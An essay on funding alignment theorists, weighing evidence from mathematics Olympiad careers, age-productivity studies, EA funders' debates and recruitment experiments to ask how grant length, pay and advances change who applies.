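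To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and Gaule multiplied each group's share of contestants by its shortfall in publications:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10.

If contestants from low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries had matched those from rich countries, contestants' total publications would have been about 10% higher and their citations 17% higher. Nearly half of the missing publications would have come from lower-middle-income countries, which had a smaller gap than low-income countries but twice as many contestants.

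The missing mathematicians might have done equally valuable work elsewhere. Agarwal and Gaule searched for the current jobs of 2,272 medallists but found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs. Some may still have useful careers that leave little trace online.

The study can't establish why the gap exists. Students in poorer countries may have trained harder for the same score, or entered mainly to win a university place. Local universities may have been worse, or families may have needed the income from a job that paid better than mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule regard their figures as a lower bound on the effect of growing up in a poor country, because they studied only people who had already reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants.

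The same calculation gives a rough estimate for short grants. Suppose that sole earners and people without savings make up 30% of those able to do alignment theory, and that half of them stay away because of how grants work. The field then loses 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of its possible theorists. Both inputs are guesses, and the Olympiad study can't supply them, because most of its contestants had left mathematics long before anyone could have offered them an alignment grant.

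Olympiad scores are also an imperfect guide to who would make a good alignment theorist. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research involves forming concepts and hypotheses, while Olympiad problems are known to have solutions that a student can find in a few hours. For some problems in agent foundations, nobody knows whether a solution exists.

### Can the money reach them?

A stipend-level grant buys much more where rents and wages are low, so it could be a very good offer to a mathematician in India. But Lightcone Commons can hardly send money to India or Russia. In 2000 the World Bank classed India as low-income and Russia as lower-middle-income, and Olympiad contestants from both income groups produced less than equally able contestants from rich countries.

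The difficulty is paying the recipient, not judging the work, and donors can pay the recipient directly if they have another way to send the money. An Indian mathematician who lives in London doesn't have this problem. But moving costs money, and a foreign doctoral student in the United States usually can't leave the university to live on a grant without a new visa.

Paying an institution can be easier than paying a person. The Alignment Project was open to researchers of any nationality in any country, subject to money-laundering checks and checks on the host organisation. According to the UK government, applications came from 42 countries and the winning projects from only eight. Most applications may have come from those eight, so without the number from each country we can't tell whether applicants from the other 34 did worse than expected.

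### Is mathematics a young person's subject?

If mathematicians did their best work before 30, the field would lose little talent under a grant system that favoured the young. G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that mathematics was a young man's game. The Fields Medal, which goes only to people under 40, helps sustain that belief, although its age limit is not evidence of what older mathematicians can do.

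Nancy Stern's *Age and Achievement in Mathematics* (1978) found no clear link between mathematicians' ages and the amount or quality of their work. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg's *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011) found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work rose over the twentieth century. By 2000, prize-winning work before 40 had become uncommon even in physics.

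Jones and Weinberg also give the best reason to expect alignment theorists to peak early. They found that scientists tended to do theoretical work at younger ages than experimental work, and that young physicists did especially well during the quantum revolution, when much of the older knowledge had stopped being useful. Alignment theory is both theoretical and new. People can't yet have 20 years of experience in the field itself, and they don't need it, because a newcomer can read most of the central papers in months.

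Studies of ordinary academics mostly find that output stays high as they age. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues examined 13,680 university professors in Quebec, across all subjects, in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008). Productivity rose sharply between the ages of 28 and 40 and more slowly from 41 to 50. Among the most active researchers, it then stayed level until retirement, and professors over 55 still produced high-impact papers.

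Results from other countries are more mixed. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) describes a study of 11,500 Norwegian scientists whose output peaked late in their careers, though those over 60 received significantly fewer citations than younger colleagues. In Spain, output rose or held steady with age among the better researchers and tended to fall among the weakest. Among Italian full professors, output declined with age, but less so for those promoted young. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018) notes that most discoveries of Nobel Prize quality are made before age 45, but that broader studies have put the peak at 40, 50 or 60.

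A field's typical pattern can also be a poor guide to any one person. *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) compared more than 8,000 researchers in 56 disciplines. Nearly two-fifths had a single peak in output, but fewer than 5% followed the classic pattern of a rapid early rise and a slow decline. A funder that preferred 25-year-olds because it expected that pattern would misjudge most researchers' careers.

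Counting papers can miss a decline in originality, and most of these studies cover people who kept academic jobs, which leaves out those who ran out of ideas and quit. So suppose Hardy was largely right, and a mathematician's yearly output halves every ten years from age 25 until retirement at 65. Someone who leaves at 33 has then done only 45% of the work of a full career. If output stays level instead, they have done 20%. Under either assumption, the field loses most of a mathematician's work when they leave in their early thirties.

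This matters less to someone who expects advanced AI within a few years, because they care about who can do the most now rather than over a lifetime. A 40-year-old does about a third as much per year as a 25-year-old of equal talent under the pessimistic assumption, but considerably more according to the Quebec figures. The Quebec figures are far better supported, although they come from people with salaries, students and departments.

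### What do AI systems leave for theorists to do?

AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Skill at finding proofs, which the Olympiad rewards, is therefore less scarce than in 2021, when Wentworth wrote his guide. If a theorist can state a conjecture precisely, an AI system may well settle it. Losing another brilliant prover may therefore hurt the field less than it used to.

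Even before these results, some people saw only a limited role for humans in proving things. In October 2025 Irving shared a post by a researcher who had saved perhaps an hour by using AI and described a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people. Another post he shared announced a project to pair difficult proofs from recent journals with formal statements of the results. A machine must then formalize the rest of each paper, so it starts from a statement that someone has already chosen.

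A large part of alignment theory is choosing what to prove, because the field is still looking for the right way to frame its problems. Irving has suggested a practical test for definitions, which is that the right one makes the most intermediate steps true on the way to the result you care about. AI can try to prove the same steps under twenty definitions in the time a person needs for one, but the theorist still has to know which result matters.

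Corrigibility shows why that is hard. An AI system might prove that a certain bonus makes an agent accept changes to its goals. The proof could be valid even if its definition of "accept" allows the agent to provoke its designers into changing those goals. Someone has to notice this and ask for a better definition. AI systems may learn to do that too, but a person would still need to understand the definition well enough to rely on it, especially if it is meant to show that the same kind of system is safe.

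Faster proofs could make each remaining theorist more valuable. Suppose a theorist spends 60% of the time proving things and 40% choosing definitions and questions. If AI makes the proving ten times as fast, work that took 100 days takes 46, and the theorist gets through about 2.2 times as much. Choosing what to prove takes up 40 of those 46 days, so even instant proofs would raise the gain to only 2.5 times. The field therefore loses more when someone who is good at choosing takes another job.

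If judgement about definitions improves with experience, the case for recruiting people in mid-career is probably stronger. A mathematician who has watched several attractive definitions fail may be better at spotting bad ones. The evidence on age doesn't test this directly, because it is based on counts of papers and citations, not of good questions.

AI also adds to a theorist's costs. Winners of Alignment Project grants can get computing power and credits for AI models on top of their funding, but a theorist on a stipend-level grant has to pay for AI out of the same money as the rent. If AI use cost $500 a month, it would take a tenth of a $60,000 grant. This would be hardest to afford for a sole earner whose family already spends more than the grant provides.

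## Would higher pay or longer grants bring in different people?

Ryan Carey argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that funders should support people for two to five years at a time. Grants to individuals usually lasted about 12 months, and some people had to reapply every year although no funder had ever refused them. Carey thought longer grants would save paperwork on both sides and let people plan further ahead, but that the biggest benefit was security. He wrote that people value security more as they get older, especially if they are trying to raise children. He also thought providing it could cost a funder less than higher salaries or better offices, because reliable grantees would probably return any money they didn't need.

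One person who had lived on grants replied that job security was a huge reason for moving to other work. Another reader compared grants with ordinary American jobs, which an employer can end with two weeks' notice. In theory, a one-year grant offers 50 more weeks of security, but many people still prefer the job because it continues without anyone having to renew it.

TsviBT's more radical proposal on LessWrong was to support new researchers for at least two years and ask for less finished work. An experienced alignment researcher would mentor each of them lightly for a year or more, then judge from how their thinking has developed whether they should continue. A good criticism of an existing approach would count as much as a new idea. An established researcher might have five "tokens" to give out, each worth two years of funding with no questions asked.

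Another researcher, who had benefited from early-career grants, said that funders had already backed many newcomers without getting any field-changing research, and that more "grifters" were now applying. TsviBT answered that most of those grants fell far short of the kind proposed. The other researcher also warned that newcomers can waste years looking for original ideas before they understand why the old ones failed. TsviBT thought alignment was probably too hard for any such programme to solve, and would rather put resources into delaying advanced AI.

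*Alignment Fellowship* proposes a fellowship modelled on the entrepreneur Peter Thiel's and asks whether $200,000 over two years is the right amount. That would be two-thirds more per year than the $60,000 grant in the household examples, for twice as long.

### Length and pay solve different problems

A longer grant at the same yearly rate could leave a family with a larger total shortfall. The sole earner with two children spends $84,000 a year and keeps about $52,000 of a $60,000 grant, so the family would be about $96,000 short after three years.

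This family needs both higher pay and a longer grant. At $100,000 a year they would keep about $83,500 after federal taxes, which is almost exactly what they spend, though some of it would go to health insurance because their subsidy would shrink. If that grant lasts only one year, they still need $28,000 in savings for the four-month gap that follows.

The single person who spends $2,000 a month already saves money during a funded year, so longer grants would help them more than higher pay. Three one-year grants leave two gaps between them, during which this person spends a total of $16,000 on living expenses.

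### Why do funders keep grants short?

Funders have little evidence by which to judge newcomers. In a public Q&A in December 2020, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said they deliberately backed projects that were likely to fail, in the hope that a few would do very well, and held renewals to a higher standard. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, argued that organisations can't take such chances as easily because firing people harms morale and a trial period takes up a supervisor's time. A short grant lets a promising but unproven person build a record that an employer can judge.

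Another reason was that Gleave set a high bar for long periods of solo work. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant, since organisations offer structure and mentoring. Some other managers worried more about bad incentives inside organisations, especially universities.

A reader objected that there weren't enough jobs, so a rejection from an AI safety organisation was weak evidence that a person couldn't do the work. Asya Bergal agreed. Gleave largely agreed, but would rather help organisations grow faster than have a large share of the field work alone. The reader also noted that the founders of those organisations had themselves managed without AI safety mentors.

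Small funders also find it hard to promise money they don't yet have. One critic of Carey's proposal said that donors typically give a fund enough money for the next year and complain if it sits in the bank. The critic also thought that the most secure workplaces, such as government departments and universities with tenure, were the least productive. Someone else asked for evidence and cited research suggesting that insecurity harms both productivity and health. Neither compared researchers doing the same work on different terms.

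In 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, a donor suggested paying people for three months at a time. The donor would rather support 14 researchers this way than pay 10 similar ones up front. One of the fund's managers replied that a 12-month grant was "already quite rough", and that on three-month grants many people would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and a graduate student can't easily enrol for part of a semester.

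The donor's calculation holds only if shorter grants don't reduce productivity too much. Fourteen researchers produce more than ten if each remains more than 10/14, or about 71%, as productive as before. If each spends four weeks out of every thirteen on applications and job hunting, the fourteen produce less than the ten would have, even if nobody leaves.

### Would new money make longer grants affordable?

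EA Funds expects much more money to reach the field soon. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what Americans intend to give to charity, with much of the early spending going towards a safe transition to advanced AI. Partly for this reason, the Transformative AI Fund concentrates on new organisations that could spend the money.

Founding an organisation usually means spending months on uncertain fundraising instead of taking a safe job, so early money should persuade more people to try. Whether a pilot project goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. A theorist with a family might benefit indirectly if one of the new organisations offered a salaried post, though an employer can also lose confidence in theory, as MIRI did.

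If the forecast is right, it weakens the case for short grants. A funder that expects to be much richer in two years gives up little by promising someone a third year of pay now. Coefficient Giving used similar reasoning in another field when it raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more giving later.

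Theorists can't live on money that donors only intend to give. A three-year grant of $60,000 a year costs $180,000, which is above the Transformative AI Fund's typical limit of $150,000 and would use nearly a fifth of the roughly $1 million it started with. The Centre for Effective Altruism's grants programme for community organisers offered two-year renewals for a while, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain. Large donors could afford long commitments to theorists today, since theoretical work costs little to fund. Small funders would first need someone else to promise them future money.

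### One person for three years or three people for one?

A funder with $300,000 that pays each person $100,000 a year can support one person for three years or three people for a year each. Carey's critic used this budget to argue that a long grant to one senior person could shut out better newcomers in the second and third years.

Whether that is right depends on how a theorist's output grows and what happens after the first year. As an illustration, assume that a newcomer has a 20% chance of being good at the work. A good theorist produces 1 unit of useful research in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, and everyone else produces nothing. One newcomer on a three-year grant then produces an average of

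0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.2 units.

Three newcomers on one-year grants produce only 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 units. They do give the funder a 49% chance of finding at least one good theorist, compared with 20%, but this helps only if that person can carry on. If c is the chance that a good theorist gets another two years of funding and is still available to accept it, the three newcomers produce

0.6 × (1 + 5c) = 0.6 + 3c units.

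| Who could have the three-year grant | Chance of being good | Average output | Three newcomers do better if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | 20% | 1.2 | 20% |
| A newcomer, if longer grants attract stronger applicants | 30% | 1.8 | 40% |
| A researcher with a strong record | 80% | 4.8 | Impossible |

If funders renew only the good theorists, the first threshold rises to about 24% when the cost of later grants is included. So trying more people makes sense for newcomers if a good one can usually get further grants. It makes much less sense for people with strong records, who were the main subject of Carey's proposal.

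c also depends on the household. A single person with low expenses can wait four months for the next grant, while a sole earner may have to take a job and never return. If c is 50% for single people and 15% for sole earners, short trials are better for single people and three-year grants are better for sole earners. A funder that gave everyone the same short trial would find good single theorists but lose most of the sole earners it had identified as good.

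### Does low pay select for commitment?

Some people see modest pay as a useful test of motives. One donor was nervous about charities that paid fully competitive wages, reasoning that staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere had less reason to mislead donors about the value of their work. A guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund's benchmark of 70% of industry pay was there "basically to prevent grift".

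Other people worry that low pay attracts applicants with no better offer. One person discussing researchers' pay on LessWrong thought very low grants would bring in more people whom companies wouldn't hire. Very high grants could too, because winning a grant may be easier than passing a company's interviews.

An example shows how both worries can be right. Suppose that to do alignment theory, committed people would accept $40,000 a year less than their best other job pays, and uncommitted people would accept no pay cut. The table ignores differences in benefits.

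| Potential applicant | Best other job | Lowest pay they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled, committed | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Highly skilled, uncommitted | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Less skilled, committed | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Less skilled, uncommitted | $45,000 | $45,000 |

A $60,000 grant is worth about as much as a $50,000 salary. At that pay, only less skilled people apply, and some of them aren't committed to the work. At $90,000, skilled people who care about the work also apply. Skilled people who don't care about it apply only once the pay reaches $120,000. Accepting low pay shows commitment only if the person gave up a better offer.

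The fund's 70% rule is better than flat low pay in this respect, because everyone gives up the same share of their income. The fund would offer the skilled applicants $84,000 and the less skilled ones $31,500, so only the committed people in each group would accept. But applicants have an incentive to exaggerate what they could earn. The rule also doesn't account for job security, so the fund may still lose a committed parent who would accept a 30% pay cut but not a one-year contract.

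### Experiments with better offers

Nobody seems to have tested how higher pay or longer grants affect who applies to do alignment theory. The closest experiments concern community and health workers in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. These experiments offer only an analogy, but the jobs also require both ability and a wish to do good.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 people to identify the needs of very poor areas. The jobs were full-time but temporary, with renewal expected while the programme lasted. The programme offered 5,000 pesos a month, about $500 at the time, at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41.

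The higher wage attracted more capable people. They scored about half a point more on a 12-point reasoning test and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, by about 0.09 standard deviations. But they were only as likely to have volunteered in the past year, and about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. The number of applicants rose by 26%, though this could have been due to chance.

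In a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, 43% of the people selected for a job took it at the lower wage, and the higher wage raised this by 15 points. The higher wage made the most difference where the job was unattractive. When the post was more than 200 kilometres from home, about 25% of the people recruiters reached accepted at the lower wage, compared with about 80% at the higher one. Better pay may therefore make up for other drawbacks, perhaps including an insecure contract. But the researchers didn't measure how well people did the work.

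*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied a job's advertised prospects while keeping the pay the same. The government was recruiting health workers for remote villages in 48 districts. Recruitment posters emphasised promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in half the districts, and service to the community in the other half. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in performance between the two groups should reflect who had applied.

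Applicants who saw the career posters had better exam results. They also seemed somewhat less attached to their communities on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among applicants with the best exam results, those who saw the career posters were as attached as those who didn't. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone with good alternatives who applies to be a village health worker probably cares about the work.

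The selection panels favoured ability, and the people they hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits. The share of underweight children under five in the places they served was 25% lower. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers had applied for the further training that promotion required. A credible prospect of a career seems to have changed who applied, even though few people went on to pursue it. This is better evidence for offering theorists a future in the field than for raising their stipends.

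The results from Uganda were much less favourable to higher pay. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied the recruitment of women who visited households part-time to give health advice and sell products for the charity BRAC. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some leaflets advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000 (about $2), all for the same job.

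The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, apparently because it made the job look more like a way to earn money than to help people. Women who took the job after seeing the highest figure did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Disappointment may explain some of the quitting, since Ashraf and colleagues say the women who quit more often were those who earned less than they had expected.

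The three studies reached different conclusions about whether a better offer weakens motivation, but they tested very different offers. The higher offer in Mexico was a third above a reasonable local wage, while the highest advertised earnings in Uganda were almost 30 times the lowest. The Ugandan women also knew little about the job, so the advertised earnings strongly affected what they thought it was for. A LessWrong reader who has followed alignment for ten years would learn much less about the work from the size of a grant, though a mathematician who has never heard of the field might react more like the women in Uganda.

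The effect of higher pay also depends on how well the employer can choose among applicants. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post and could compare their exam results, while BRAC's recruiters had two or three applicants per position. The Long-Term Future Fund had about five applications per grant in 2023–24, but no exam can identify a good alignment theorist. Higher pay would probably attract stronger applicants but also more people who mainly want the money, so a fund would need to spend more on judging applications.

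A funder could test this, as the Mexican government did. It could advertise one-year grants in some mathematics departments and three-year grants at the same yearly rate in others, then compare the ages, savings and records of the people who apply.

### Which obstacles would each change remove?

People stay away because they lack cash, dislike the risk, have better offers or can't get a funder's attention.

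| Change | Cash | Risk | Opportunity cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at the same yearly pay | Fewer gaps, but no help before the first grant | Large help | Little help | No help |
| Higher yearly pay | Easier to save for a gap | Some help | Helps people with moderate offers | No help |
| Advances during a wait | Large help | Little help | No help | No help |
| Pay for some months after a refusal | Covers part of the gap | Some help | Little help | No help |
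| Salaried post | Steady pay once hired | Large help | Adds benefits and often pay | Few posts |
| Tokens held by established theorists | No help before funding | Two years' security | Depends on the pay | Mostly helps people they know |

Advances could be cheap. A fund might lend the single person $8,000 for a four-month wait and write off the loan if it rejected the renewal. If it renewed 70% of grants, it would lose an average of $2,400 per loan. For the sole earner, who needs $28,000, the average loss would be $8,400, far less than another year's grant. Sometimes a funder only needs to pay on time. One applicant to Lightspeed Grants, a programme that promised fast decisions, got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later.

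A payment after a refusal would also give people time to find other work. One forum reader suggested that a funder who gives $1 million one year should automatically give $200,000 the next. A fifth of a $60,000 grant is $12,000, which would support the single person for six months but the sole earner for less than two. Telling people clearly and early that a grant is ending would cost nothing. One safety researcher could cope with an uncertain income with six months' notice that a grant was ending, but had applied too late, been refused and had to stop work for a while.

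Salaried posts help with most of these problems but take away some of a theorist's independence. A partial alternative is a virtual research institute, which can employ someone who still chooses their own research. A board member of one such institute explained in the Long-Term Future Fund discussion that these institutes can provide health cover and usually charge lower overheads than universities. The researcher still has to raise the money for their own salary.

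Higher pay or longer grants won't bring in people who don't apply because they think a fund isn't meant for them. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader pointed out that the fund's description of suitable applicants seemed to leave out very senior people. The fund replied that it was happy to support people with ten or more years of experience, and that the wording was a compromise with other parts of its parent organisation. A 50-year-old mathematician who read only the description might have seen no point in applying.
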